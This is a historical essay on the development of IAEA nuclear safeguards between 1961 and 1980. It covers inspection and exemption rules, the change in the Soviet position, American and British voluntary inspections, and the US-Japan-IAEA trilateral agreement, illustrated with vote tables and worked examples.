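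Even 20 inspections a year would not have met the original aim for the full year. Suppose each interval left an error of 0.2 kilograms. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the error for the year would be 0.2 × √20, or about 0.9 kilograms. If a badly set instrument caused the same error each time, the total would be 4 kilograms. The 200-gram criterion limited how much could disappear unnoticed between two visits, but a government could still take a small amount in every interval.

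For every reactor below the top band, the table set only a maximum number of inspections. The agency had to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. It also had to weigh the same factors the AEC used to plan its own visits, such as whether the country had a reprocessing plant.

### Resident and unannounced inspection

At large plants, the agency could go beyond scheduled visits by keeping inspectors at the site more or less continuously or by sending them without warning. The AEC staff thought both might be necessary at large reactors and reprocessing plants.

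An inspector who visits a plant has to measure the material there and compare it with the books, but one who stays can watch the places where material might leave and check seals that would show whether anyone had opened them. The AEC staff pointed out that safeguards only had to establish whether someone had removed material. If inspectors could be sure that nobody had, they did not need to know exactly how much was left. Resident inspection therefore offered a way round the measurement errors at a reactor like Yankee.

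The staff also hoped that instruments could do some of the inspection work. An ordinary power meter was of limited use, because its readings do not show exactly how much plutonium a reactor has produced and the operator could tamper with it. A device that recorded whether someone had removed the reactor's lid would be more useful, but the staff admitted that making instruments tamper-proof was not easy.

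INFCIRC/66 allowed surprise visits by dropping the notice requirement wherever inspectors had access at all times, as far as effective safeguards required. The agency and the parties still had to settle the procedures in each safeguards agreement, so a government could bargain over them. The Inspectors Document's rules on visas, points of entry and travel routes also still applied. An inspector might surprise a plant's manager, as one did at Yankee in April 1965, but it would be harder to surprise a government that had just admitted the inspector to the country.

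In other respects the 1965 rules were gentler than those of 1961. The agency now "reviewed" a plant's design instead of approving it, and only to make sure that safeguards would work there. It could not ask a state to stop building or running a plant unless the Board explicitly decided that it should. Inspectors could not operate equipment or direct the staff to perform particular operations, so they could not order operators to swap fuel elements as a test, as American inspectors sometimes had.

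### What the rules exempted

Both sets of rules exempted small quantities from safeguards. In 1961 the limit for plutonium and highly enriched uranium was 200 grams per country, counting all the peaceful nuclear material that governments had reported to the agency. Once a country's total passed that limit, safeguards applied to everything the agency had supplied, including the first 200 grams. Up to 1 kilogram, the agency applied only "nominal" safeguards, with one routine report a year and no routine inspections.

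INFCIRC/66 replaced this threshold with an allowance. A state could ask the agency to exempt up to the following amounts, however much other material it had:

- 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined;
- 10 metric tons of natural uranium, including depleted uranium with more than 0.5 per cent uranium-235;
- 20 metric tons of more depleted uranium;
- 20 metric tons of thorium, which a reactor can turn into another fissionable material, uranium-233.

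Enriched uranium counted more heavily toward the exemption limit than in the inspection table. For uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, only the weight of the uranium-235 counted, so a country could exempt 5 kilograms of uranium at 20 per cent. A limit of one effective kilogram would have allowed 25 kilograms.

The IAEA's rules exempted up to ten metric tons of natural uranium, or about eleven short tons. At the London talks of 1959, officials had put the minimum load for a natural-uranium reactor at seven short tons. A state that built such a reactor without safeguarded equipment could therefore have fuelled it with exempted uranium, and the plutonium it produced would also have been outside IAEA safeguards. The supplier could still impose its own conditions.

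The rules also exempted material that came under safeguards only because it was produced or used in a small reactor. Each reactor had to be below 3 thermal megawatts, and a country's exempted reactors could not exceed 6 megawatts in total. At Yankee's ratio of plutonium to heat, 6 megawatts would yield about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year. Reactors that run on natural uranium tend to make more. A government would need several years to collect enough for a bomb this way, which may explain why the IAEA accepted the risk.

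### The same procedures for every route

Much of the early argument in Vienna had confused the question of what brings a plant under safeguards with the question of what inspectors do once it is covered. The AEC staff thought this confusion had greatly slowed agreement. For example, delegates debated at length which kinds of IAEA assistance should "trigger" safeguards, although few expected the agency to supply much.

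The rules eventually made inspection procedures depend on a plant's type and capacity, not on how it had come under safeguards. A 600-megawatt reactor that a government had volunteered for safeguards and an identical one built with American help would both be open to inspectors at all times. Smyth told the committee that the system was "identical in all cases".

The common rules made the transfers much easier to negotiate because American officials could offer every government the same published terms. Japan did not have to worry that different wording in its agreement with Washington would lead to stricter treatment than Norway received. A buyer could not get a lighter inspection schedule by choosing another supplier that also used the IAEA.

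The rules were only partly uniform, because each agreement still determined what came under safeguards and for how long. INFCIRC/66 called it "desirable" for agreements to keep safeguards on produced material, but safeguards could end when an agreement expired. Agreements based on the 1961 system, including those for the earliest transfers, stayed on that system unless all the states involved asked to switch to the new rules.

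### Reprocessing and fuel plants

In 1965 the IAEA had detailed procedures only for reactors, research facilities and stored material. It had none for reprocessing and fuel plants, which worried the AEC staff more. In 1966 the Board added rules for reprocessing plants. In 1968 it added rules for conversion and fabrication plants, which turn nuclear material into usable forms and then into fuel. Both sets of rules appear as annexes to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968).

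The new thresholds were much lower than those for reactors. At a reprocessing plant that handled up to 5 effective kilograms a year, inspectors could make two routine visits. Above 5 kilograms they could come at any time, a right that applied to reactors only above 60. Above 60 kilograms, the agency would normally inspect a reprocessing plant continuously. Operators had to report every month. The limits for conversion and fabrication plants were similar, and inspectors were to concentrate on plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

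These plants could mix safeguarded material with material from elsewhere, a problem that reactors rarely raised. At a reprocessing plant that was not itself under safeguards, the agency and the state could agree to limit inspection to the storage area until the operators moved safeguarded fuel into the rest of the plant. If the operators could not process that fuel separately, the whole batch came under safeguards. Afterwards the state and the agency agreed on which part of the output would stay under safeguards.

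The rules for fuel plants also had to prevent a state from reducing its obligations by blending safeguarded uranium with other uranium. If a plant blended 10 kilograms of safeguarded uranium enriched to 20 per cent with 90 kilograms of other uranium enriched to 10 per cent, it would have 100 kilograms enriched to 11 per cent. The safeguarded uranium counted as 0.4 effective kilograms before blending, and it takes about 33 kilograms of the blend to equal that amount. The agency would therefore keep safeguards on 33 kilograms, although only 10 kilograms of safeguarded uranium had gone in. In other cases, such as when the safeguarded uranium supplied at least 30 per cent of the fissionable isotopes and raised the enrichment of the rest, the whole blend stayed under safeguards.

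The Board made both annexes provisional and required a review after two years of use, because nobody had much experience of inspecting such plants. Enrichment plants still had no annex of their own by 1968, although the general rules listed them among the principal nuclear facilities and provided for further procedures "as necessary".

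## How the Soviet Union came to support IAEA inspection

The Board adopted its first inspection rules in January 1961 over the opposition of the Soviet Union, its allies and several non-aligned countries. By the time it approved their replacement in 1965, the Soviet Union had come to support inspection, and nobody voted against the new rules.

Soviet diplomats had not always objected to inspection. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who sat on the IAEA's Board for France for 23 years, describes the earlier negotiations in the agency's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, a volume of personal reflections. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected international ownership of nuclear plants as a limit on its sovereignty, but it later accepted periodic international inspections in principle. In 1954, when it discussed Eisenhower's proposal with Washington, it complained that nobody could cleanly separate peaceful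 nuclear production from production for weapons, and then asked for a meeting of experts on how to prevent diversion. Its hostility to the IAEA's rules a few years later therefore needs explaining, as does its eventual support for inspection.

Fischer attributes much of the Soviet Union's reluctance to support IAEA safeguards to Euratom. In June 1958 American and Euratom negotiators finished initialling agreements that left Euratom to inspect American supplies to its members. This kept IAEA inspectors out of West Germany, the country Moscow distrusted most, so the Soviet Union had little reason to help strengthen the agency's safeguards. But Euratom cannot be the whole explanation, because the two sides already disagreed sharply in 1957, when a commission was preparing the agency's first programme.

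### The case against the first rules

On 27 June 1958 India proposed that the IAEA not set up a safeguards division for the time being. The Soviet Union, its allies, Egypt and Indonesia backed the proposal, but the Board rejected it 17 to 6. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved one-off safeguards for a Japanese research reactor that was to run on three tons of Canadian uranium.

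The State Department's *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960), an instruction to American embassies, summarises opponents' objections as the Board drafted general rules. Soviet bloc members called the system onerous, too detailed and scientifically questionable. They also said it discriminated against countries without advanced nuclear industries, since only those countries would be inspected. They wanted the agency to work out safeguards separately for each project. India made similar arguments but said it would accept a system that applied to every country alike. It also considered uranium and nuclear equipment ordinary commercial goods that needed no safeguards.

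The complaint about discrimination was partly justified. The Euratom members, the Soviet Union's allies and the countries with nuclear weapons all expected to stay free of IAEA inspectors, while other governments had to admit foreign inspectors to their most advanced research sites. But the Soviet proposal to set separate terms for each project would have left more room for unequal treatment, and the Japanese case had shown how long the Board could argue over a single small reactor.

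The dispute moved to the General Conference in September 1960. According to the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Report of the United States Delegation to the Fourth Regular Session* (1961), Soviet delegates now accused Western countries of using the agency to control and supervise nuclear science elsewhere. India drafted an alternative, which Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) and Indonesia co-sponsored. It graded a country's obligations by the material it received:

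- For any nuclear material, the country would promise to use it only for peaceful purposes.
- For plutonium or enriched uranium above quantities set by the Board, it would also submit accounts.
- For material of weapon strength, again above set quantities, it would negotiate a schedule of inspections with the agency.

The agency would also have had to consider whether the country had the industry and technology to divert the material. Under this plan, a country receiving natural uranium would only have had to promise not to divert it, even though a reactor could turn part of it into plutonium.

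### How the members voted

The Board had provisionally approved the rules on 7 April 1960, by 16 votes to none. A telegram to the State Department (1960) reported that the Soviet bloc, India and Ceylon abstained. The United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria, did not vote, and Indonesia was absent. Japan and the Philippines were the only Asian countries to vote in favor, and South Africa was the only African one.

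The Board then voted 19 to 1 to send the text to the General Conference, although the Statute did not require it to. Canada voted against, and India, Ceylon and the United Arab Republic did not take part. The Board had only 23 members including those four, so the three from the Soviet bloc must have voted in favour. They may have expected to find more allies in the full membership.

The opponents found more support in the Conference but were outvoted. It voted 43 to 19, with 2 abstentions, to take note of the rules and ask the Board to consider members' views before putting the rules into effect. Eight of the nineteen opponents came from the Soviet bloc. The other eleven were Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon, Cuba, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Iraq, Morocco, the United Arab Republic and Yugoslavia. The United States had also moved in committee to prevent a vote on India's alternative, and its motion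 passed 35 to 21.

Western governments met in London that December to agree on tactics. They wanted the Board to settle the matter in January and planned to avoid answering the opponents' arguments in detail. The Board gave its final approval that month. Charles Thomas later told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that there had been "many negative votes".

The table lists the main votes for which there are exact figures. For 1958, "for" means a vote to reject India's proposal.

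| Date | Body and subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1958 | Board, safeguards division | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| January 1959 | Board, safeguards for the Japanese reactor | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| April 1960 | Board, provisional approval of the first rules | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| Autumn 1960 | General Conference, first rules | 43 | 19 | 2 |
| Autumn 1963 | General Conference, extension to large reactors | 57 | 4 | 6 |
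| February 1965 | Board, provisional approval of INFCIRC/66 | 22 | 0 | 2 |

The change is clearest in the General Conference votes, because the Board could vote without opposition even when its members seriously disagreed, as in April 1960. Between 1960 and 1963, the number of governments voting against the rules at the Conference fell from 19 to 4. Even if all eight Soviet bloc members had switched, they would account for only about half of the fall, so several other governments must also have stopped voting against the rules.

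American officials slightly overstated how much agreement there was in 1965. Seaborg, Smyth and Thomas all told Congress that the Board had approved the revised rules unanimously in February, but Fischer records two abstentions. The General Conference and the Board both approved the rules unanimously that September.

### When Moscow changed its position

In the autumn of 1961 the Soviet Union was still openly hostile to safeguards. Its officials described them as a capitalist spider's web that would choke the nuclear progress of developing countries. That October, the General Conference confirmed Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist whom Washington favoured, as Director General. Vassily Emelyanov, the Soviet governor, walked out and announced that he would neither speak to Eklund nor answer his letters.

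In February 1963 the Board agreed, without a dissenting vote, that the rules should cover reactors of any size. This may have been an early sign that Soviet opposition was softening, but it is weak evidence, because the Soviet bloc had also abstained in April 1960 and then opposed the rules at the General Conference five months later.

The first firm date for Soviet support is June 1963, when the Soviet Union joined the other Board members in provisionally approving the extension of safeguards to large reactors and calling for a review of the whole system. Emelyanov told the Board that his government had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. This claim was hard to reconcile with Soviet conduct over the previous five years, and Fischer writes that it startled the audience.

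### Explanations for the change

Fischer discusses several possible reasons for the change in Soviet position but quotes no Soviet document that gives one. Emelyanov denied that the position had changed, so his statement doesn't explain why it did. Any account of why the Soviet Union voted as it did is therefore an inference.

Goldschmidt, who was on the Board at the time, attributed the change mainly to better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The improvement in relations led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The treaty cannot have caused the change, because the governments signed it in August 1963, two months after Emelyanov spoke, but the wider improvement in relations fits the dates well. That improvement would explain why Moscow stopped obstructing a project that mattered to Washington, but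 not why Moscow came to see inspection as useful to itself.

The break with China did not by itself change Soviet policy, though it might have taught the Soviet Union that nuclear help could backfire. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that Soviet experts had worked with the designers of the Chinese bomb, and that his government had packed a prototype bomb for shipment to China and cancelled the delivery only at the last moment. Fischer warns that Khrushchev was not always a reliable witness. Moscow recalled its advisers from China in the summer of 1960, but shortly afterward the Soviet bloc voted against the IAEA's rules in Vienna, and Moscow remained hostile for at least another year. Its concern about China may have grown as the Chinese came closer to their first test in 1964.

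Fischer has "no doubt" that the underlying cause of the Soviet change was concern about West Germany and its growing nuclear programme. NATO was considering a multilateral nuclear force, and French, German and Italian politicians had held half-secret talks that suggested West Germany and Italy might acquire the bomb. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards if West Germany did the same. The offer supports Fischer's view, although it came three years after the Soviet change.

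Fischer's explanation is incomplete because he uses West Germany to explain both Soviet policies. Euratom still kept IAEA inspectors out of the country in 1963, and he accepts that nobody could be certain they would ever get in. Something else must have made Moscow think a stronger IAEA was now worth supporting. Most plausibly, fear of a West German bomb gave the Soviet Union a reason to want inspection, and better relations with Washington made it easier to pursue inspection through the IAEA.

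The Soviet Union may also have supported inspection because it was a nuclear supplier itself. Its experience with China had shown that it could lose control of what it exported, and common rules would restrain Western exporters as well. This is the least supported explanation. If it had been the main motive, we might expect Moscow to have placed its own exports under IAEA inspection, as the United States was doing. When American officials told Congress in April 1965 how transfers to the IAEA were progressing, they mentioned American and British agreements but no Soviet ones.

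### What Soviet support changed

Writing rules became much easier for the Board. Fischer quotes a critic who called the text produced by the arguments before 1961 "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". Smyth told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the working group that rewrote this text had debated politics, but in a generally reasonable way. The Board then unanimously approved additions for reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel plants in 1968. Fischer attributes this progress largely to the new Soviet attitude.

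He also thinks the system gained legitimacy once both superpowers supported it, though this is harder to measure. A non-aligned government that objected to inspection after 1963 could no longer count on Soviet backing, and calling safeguards a Western scheme became less convincing. The fall in opposing votes is consistent with this, but some governments had other reasons not to object. India, for example, was planning to buy large power reactors from Canada and the United States, which Fischer suggests may explain why it did not object to extending the rules.

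By April 1965 the agency's eleven inspectors included one each from the Soviet Union, Hungary, Burma and Yugoslavia. Burma and Yugoslavia had both voted against the first rules. Smyth did not say when these four inspectors were appointed, so their appointments may not have resulted from the Soviet change. He also did not describe a formal balance between East and West. The agency tried to choose inspectors whom the host country would accept as neutral.

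Soviet support did not open the Soviet bloc to inspection. When the committee's executive director asked how many inspections the IAEA had made behind the Iron Curtain, Smyth answered, "None." He also confirmed that the agency had supplied no material to reactors there. The rules bound only states that signed an agreement, so the Soviet Union could vote for them without admitting inspectors.

### Whether the transfers depended on it

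The first trilateral agreement, with Japan, came in September 1963, three months after Emelyanov's statement. The timing suggests a connection, though Japan had proposed the agreement in September 1958, and the United States had agreed to go ahead once the agency was ready. In 1961 the two governments and Canada proposed consultations on replacing bilateral safeguards with the IAEA's. Fischer calls the agreement the first significant result of the American transfer policy and notes that it came soon after the Soviet reversal.

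The transfer also did not need Soviet votes, because supporters of safeguards had a clear majority on the Board from 1958. The 1961 rules were enough for the earliest transfers. The IAEA made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

The twelve countries with trilateral agreements by April 1965 were the first to transfer, and none of them had opposed the rules or abstained at the General Conference of 1960. The United States could therefore probably have made these transfers even if Moscow had remained hostile, though Soviet opposition might have made some of the twelve governments more hesitant.

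Soviet support should have mattered more in countries that had voted against the rules, but early results were few. Neither India nor Indonesia had completed a transfer by April 1965. Yugoslavia had accepted IAEA safeguards on a research reactor, but that was in 1962, before the Soviet Union changed its position.

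## American reactors opened to IAEA inspectors

Soviet support did not address the complaint that inspection was only for other countries. The IAEA Statute let a state volunteer its own nuclear activities for safeguards, and in 1962 the United States became the first nuclear power to do so.

### Four small reactors

The Board accepted the American invitation on 28 February 1962, and the agreement took effect on 1 June. According to the preamble in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1962), the agreement was meant to support the agency's safeguards and provide it with "a field laboratory". The agency needed one because it had adopted its first safeguards rules only the year before and had almost nowhere to test them.

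The AEC owned all four reactors. Two were at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, one for general research and a smaller one for medical research, and both ran on uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The Experimental Boiling Water Reactor, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, used mostly slightly enriched fuel. The fourth reactor, a small power station run by the city of Piqua, Ohio, also used mostly slightly enriched fuel and was cooled by an organic liquid. Inspectors could therefore practise on several designs, all small enough for the 1961 rules to cover.

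The United States promised not to use the reactors, or any plutonium they produced during the agreement, for a military purpose. Basic research counted as peaceful whoever sponsored it, so the armed forces could in principle have paid for experiments at Brookhaven. The commitment lasted only one year for the Argonne reactor and two years for the others.

### Surprise visits to Yankee

Small reactors could not show whether inspection would work at a plant that made plutonium in bulk. The Board approved rules for large reactors in February 1964, and by 12 March Washington had announced that it would open the Yankee power station at Rowe, Massachusetts. Inspectors would now enter a business as well as government laboratories. *Atomic Plant to Be Under International Control* (1964), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, described Yankee as a $57 million investment by twelve American companies.

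The new agreement (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards*, 1964) took effect on 1 August. It covered Yankee, Piqua and the two Brookhaven reactors for five years, though either side could end it on six months' notice. Yankee made enough plutonium to entitle inspectors to access at all times. The agency could station them in the United States and send them to the plant without warning. If the two sides calculated different amounts of plutonium, the agency's figure stood until they settled the matter.

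In May 1965 the AEC sent the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a count of the inspections so far:

| Reactor | Heat output (thermal megawatts) | Routine inspections allowed a year | Inspections by May 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental Boiling Water Reactor | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Brookhaven medical reactor | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Brookhaven graphite reactor | 20 | No limit | 7 |
| Piqua | 45.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Yankee | 600 | No limit | 3 |

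The limits for the small reactors are the initial ones from 1962. If they stayed in force, the agency could have made about six visits each to Piqua and the medical reactor by then, and it made most of them. It had no limit on visits to the graphite reactor but went only about once every five months.

Two of the three inspections at Yankee came without notice to the government or the plant's managers. For the latest, a single Argentinian inspector arrived one morning. The managers promptly told the AEC, which chose not to send anyone to accompany him. On other visits, AEC safeguards staff usually went along. Myron Kratzer, who directed the AEC's Division of International Affairs, said the visits were "something of a demonstration project" and his staff went to see how the IAEA worked and pick up ideas, not from lack of trust.

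Smyth told the committee that opening the reactors demonstrated American belief that safeguards were "not an intrusion on national sovereignty". More narrowly, the Yankee visits showed that a private company with electricity to sell would accept surprise inspections, and Smyth knew of no problems with any of the agency's inspections. American negotiators could cite this when another government worried about disruption. But Yankee had received only three visits in about nine months, and the US government wanted the inspections to succeed. The visits could not show how inspectors would fare with a host that resented them, or how a plant would cope with inspectors who stayed all year.

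### Following the fuel to West Valley

Opening Yankee also gave the agency its first chance to inspect a reprocessing plant. In August and September 1967 its inspectors followed about ten tons of Yankee's spent fuel to the Nuclear Fuel Services plant at West Valley, New York. The Board had adopted its provisional rules for such plants only the year before.

Much of the chemical work took place behind concrete walls five feet thick. The IAEA's *More Experience in Safeguards* describes how the inspectors observed the process, checked quantities and analysed samples. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, this was also the agency's first use of resident inspection, and unaccounted-for material came to less than 0.3 per cent of what passed through the West Valley plant, well below the 2 or 3 per cent that disarmament studies had expected. If the same percentage held for plutonium, up to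 about 300 grams of a year's output from Yankee would be unaccounted for.

The result was encouraging, but repeating it would take many inspectors. The agency assigned ten or eleven people for several weeks, about as many inspectors as it had employed in total two years earlier. The plant's operators were also cooperating in an exercise meant to test the method.

### Bates asks for something in return

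At the April 1965 hearing, Representative Bates asked which other countries had volunteered reactors they had built without outside help. "Up to this time none," Kratzer replied. The United States had asked several, and Kratzer expected some, though not all, to agree. "I like a little quid pro quo," Bates said. If the United States was going to open its plants, he wanted other countries to open theirs too.

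American officials had also considered reciprocity. An internal list of arms control proposals, since published by the U.S. State Department, includes "Reciprocal inspection of large peaceful nuclear reactors both here and abroad." But the United States had opened Yankee without making reciprocity a condition, so the only thing it could withhold if another country declined was the inspections at Yankee. Ending those would have hurt the agency more than that country.

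Bates's complaint applied mainly to other industrial countries. Japan, Norway and the other countries with trilateral agreements already had to accept IAEA inspectors at their American-supplied reactors. In their view, the United States had been slow to reciprocate.

Britain followed seven weeks after the hearing. On 16 June 1965 Lord Chalfont, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that the government would negotiate IAEA safeguards for its civil power station at Bradwell in Essex (Hansard, 1965). He hoped that other countries would take similar steps. The agreement entered into force on 1 September 1966.

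Bradwell was a harder test of inspection than Yankee. At full load, its two reactors could together produce nearly 1,100 megawatts of heat and about a kilogram of plutonium a day. The IAEA's *More Important Safeguards Developments* calls it the first large station under safeguards that was part of a national electricity network and ran more or less continuously. The British government said the station could run efficiently while giving inspectors access at all times.

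Britain also eased the visa rules that made surprise inspections difficult. In the supplementary agreement, printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agreements for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1966), Britain promised inspectors visas valid for at least twelve months and unlimited entries. It also recognised the agency's right to station resident inspectors in the country.

The British government found it much easier to open one civil power station that it had picked than to accept inspection wherever American supplies went. In June 1965 American officials proposed that both countries accept IAEA safeguards on all materials and equipment that moved between them under a new bilateral agreement. The British called this a very difficult question, and in December they were still proposing to send experts to Washington to discuss it.

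Canada and Japan came closer to what Bates wanted. Under their bilateral agreement, each government could inspect the covered plants and materials in the other's territory, and in June 1966 they transferred those rights to the IAEA. But Canada had no nuclear weapons, so the arrangement did not address the complaint about countries that did.

### Johnson's offer of 1967

The complaint became more serious when governments negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty would require countries without nuclear weapons, but not the nuclear powers, to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In 1967 Japan and the European Community countries without nuclear weapons objected.

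Their objection was largely commercial. They feared that inspections would disrupt their plants' efficient operation and expose industrial secrets to inspectors, while American and British competitors would face neither problem. The State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* says that by late 1967 the issue had become a serious obstacle to the treaty.

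On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. He said that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all its nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later.

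This was far broader than the earlier agreements, which had named each reactor. The Bureau credits the two offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries, and notes that West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance. But according to Fischer, Japan and the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons still refused to ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what inspections they would have to accept.

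Between 1970 and 1971 an IAEA committee worked out the safeguards the treaty required. The United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the countries without nuclear weapons combined, so inspecting every plant they had offered would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that were advanced in design or mattered to international competition, and Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea. The countries that had demanded equal treatment thus accepted that inspectors would visit most American plants less often than their own, or not at all.

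### What the 1980 agreement promised

Britain's agreement came into force first, on 14 August 1978. *BREXATOM* (2019), a paper on Britain's departure from Euratom, calls it the first "voluntary offer agreement", meaning a safeguards agreement that a nuclear-weapon state makes without a treaty requiring it. The United States signed its own in November 1977. The Senate consented unanimously, and the agreement entered into force on 9 December 1980.

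It worked as follows:

1. The United States gave the IAEA a list of plants not associated with activities of direct national security significance. It alone decided which plants belonged on the list.
2. The agency chose plants from the list and inspected them by the same procedures it used at similar plants in countries without nuclear weapons.
3. Under a protocol, the agency could require other listed plants to submit design information and accounts without routine inspections.
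4. The United States could take a plant off the list, or move nuclear material from a listed plant to an unlisted one.

The fourth provision made the 1980 agreement weaker in one respect than those of the 1960s. In 1964 the United States had promised not to use Yankee's plutonium for any military purpose while the agreement lasted. It could send the plutonium to a plant without safeguards, but for anything above a small allowance it had to put an equal amount of other material under inspection. The 1980 agreement placed no limit on how the United States could use its nuclear material. Inspectors could check that any withdrawals of material followed the agreement's terms, but those terms allowed the United States to withdraw material for weapons.

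Even the stricter promise of 1964 had constrained the United States little, because it produced plutonium for weapons in other reactors, outside the agreement, and did not need Yankee's. A diversion of plutonium to weapons would have changed Japan's military position, but the same diversion at Yankee would have made almost no difference to the United States. More inspections of American power stations could not remove that inequality, because the treaty let the United States keep its weapons.

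The offers aimed at a more limited equality. The British government later told Parliament that it had made its offer to show that countries without nuclear weapons would not be at a commercial disadvantage (Hansard, 1983). The preamble to the American agreement gives the same reason.

By this test the results were mixed. The United States listed more than 200 plants, and in 1981 the agency chose its first three, two power reactors and a fuel fabrication plant. It changed its selection about every two years, and by the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, under either the agreement or the protocol. Fuel manufacturers therefore bore some of the same burden as their foreign competitors, but most American power companies did not.

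The agency also inspected an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, from 1983 to 1985, and its inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls unannounced. Enrichment was among the most sensitive civil technologies, so this was better evidence than the Yankee inspections that the agency could work at sites with industrial secrets. But American officials still worried about those secrets. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a fact sheet from DTIRP, a US defence programme that prepared sites for arms control inspections, calls the loss of classified and proprietary information to IAEA inspectors the main security concern.

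Between 1990 and 1993 the agency selected no American plants for inspection because it lacked the money. It resumed inspections in 1994, after President Bill Clinton offered to place surplus material from the weapons programme under safeguards, and the United States reimbursed the cost. The 2006 version of the fact sheet listed more than 250 eligible civil plants. Inspectors were then visiting four sites, all of which held highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and none of which was a power reactor.

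## The three-party transfer agreement, clause by clause

The agreements that opened Yankee and the other American reactors needed only two parties, because the United States was volunteering its own plants. To hand over its inspection rights in another country, it needed an agreement with both that country and the IAEA. Smyth signed the first three-party agreement for the United States, Sigvard Eklund for the IAEA and Fujio Uchida for Japan, in Vienna on 23 September 1963, and it took effect on 1 November.

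The copy of the *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963) in "The World and Japan" Database has 26 sections and two annexes. The 1958 agreement between the United States and Japan stayed in force and still governed what the United States supplied.

### Two pledges and one list

In Section 1, Japan promised not to use American equipment or materials "in such a way as to further any military purpose". It had made much the same promise to the United States in 1958. Now it was making the promise to the IAEA as well, so the agency's Board of Governors could act on a breach.

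The United States made a narrower promise in Section 2. It agreed not to use any plutonium or other fissionable material for military purposes if Japan had produced it with American supplies and sent it to the United States. The 1958 agreement gave Washington first option on Japan's surplus plutonium, so without this pledge, plutonium from Japanese power stations could have been used in American bombs. The pledge did not cover the uranium that the United States had originally supplied, which it could use for any purpose if Japan returned it.

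In Section 3, the IAEA undertook to apply safeguards to find out whether both governments were keeping their promises. It did so only for items on an inventory, which the agency maintained and sent to both governments every three months. Annex A divided the inventory into four categories:

1. equipment and devices that the United States had transferred to Japan;
2. materials that it had transferred to Japan;
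3. fissionable material that Japan produced with any listed item;
4. fissionable material produced in this way that Japan had since sent to the United States.

The inventory also covered some things that were not American. It included any nuclear material that Japan used in a listed reactor, and any plant while it was using or processing listed material. A Japanese reactor that used only Japanese fuel would not be listed. If Japan loaded American fuel into a reactor it had built itself, IAEA inspectors could visit that reactor for as long as the fuel was there. Once the operators removed the fuel, the reactor came off the inventory, but the plutonium it had made stayed on.

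The inventory was part of the agreement, so each delivery changed what the agreement covered without renegotiation. Gorove called such contracts "umbrella" agreements. He listed Argentina, Austria, Israel, the Philippines, Taiwan, South Africa and South Vietnam among the countries that signed similar ones after Japan.

### What stayed off the inspectors' schedule

Section 3 also repeated the exemptions in the agency's 1961 rules, including thresholds of 200 grams for plutonium or fully enriched uranium and 10 metric tons for natural uranium. Each threshold applied to Japan's total reported stock, so Japan could not stay below it by splitting its purchases among countries.

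For partly enriched uranium, the threshold depended on the enrichment:

threshold in kilograms = 0.2 ÷ (enrichment)²

The limit is therefore 5 kilograms at 20 per cent enrichment and 125 kilograms at 4 per cent. The 1958 agreement allowed Japan up to 2,700 kilograms of uranium-235, so its first sizeable delivery of reactor fuel would have exceeded whichever limit applied.

Japan could also name small reactors for exemption, within the size limits in the agency's rules. Mines and ore-processing plants were exempt altogether.

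### One fuel shipment from arrival to return

To see how the sections worked together, suppose the United States sends 4,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent to a Japanese power reactor with a heat output of 50 megawatts. An American company built the reactor, which is already on the inventory, and the IAEA has reviewed its design under Annex B. The fuel arrives in Japan on 1 March.

Under Sections 6 and 7, the two governments must normally notify the IAEA within two weeks of the fuel's arrival, in this case by 15 March. They send a single joint notification that gives the type, form and quantity of the material, the dates of shipment and receipt, and the recipient. Because the notification is joint, Japan cannot understate the delivery unless the United States agrees to the false figure. If the shipment had been a ton or less of natural uranium, the governments could have reported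 it in a quarterly notification instead.

The IAEA then has thirty days to decline. If it receives the notification on 15 March and has not replied by 14 April that it is unable to apply safeguards "for unforeseeable reasons that may emerge", the fuel goes on the inventory automatically. About six weeks could pass between the fuel's arrival and its listing, but American inspectors would keep their rights until then, since Section 5 suspended them only for items on the inventory.

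Once the reactor is running on the new fuel, Annex B requires Japan to keep operating and accounting records and to send the agency routine reports, normally twice a year. The number of inspections depends on the amount of material. The fuel counts as 6.4 kilograms of fully enriched uranium (4,000 × 0.04²). If the reactor made as much plutonium per unit of heat as Yankee, it would also produce about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. Under the 1961 table, the agency may make up to two routine inspections a year for either amount.

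Section 8 covers the plutonium. Japan might declare 4 kilograms in its first six-monthly report, and the IAEA would list it on receiving the report. But safeguards apply from the moment the reactor produces the plutonium, so Japan could not lawfully use it without restriction in the months before it reports.

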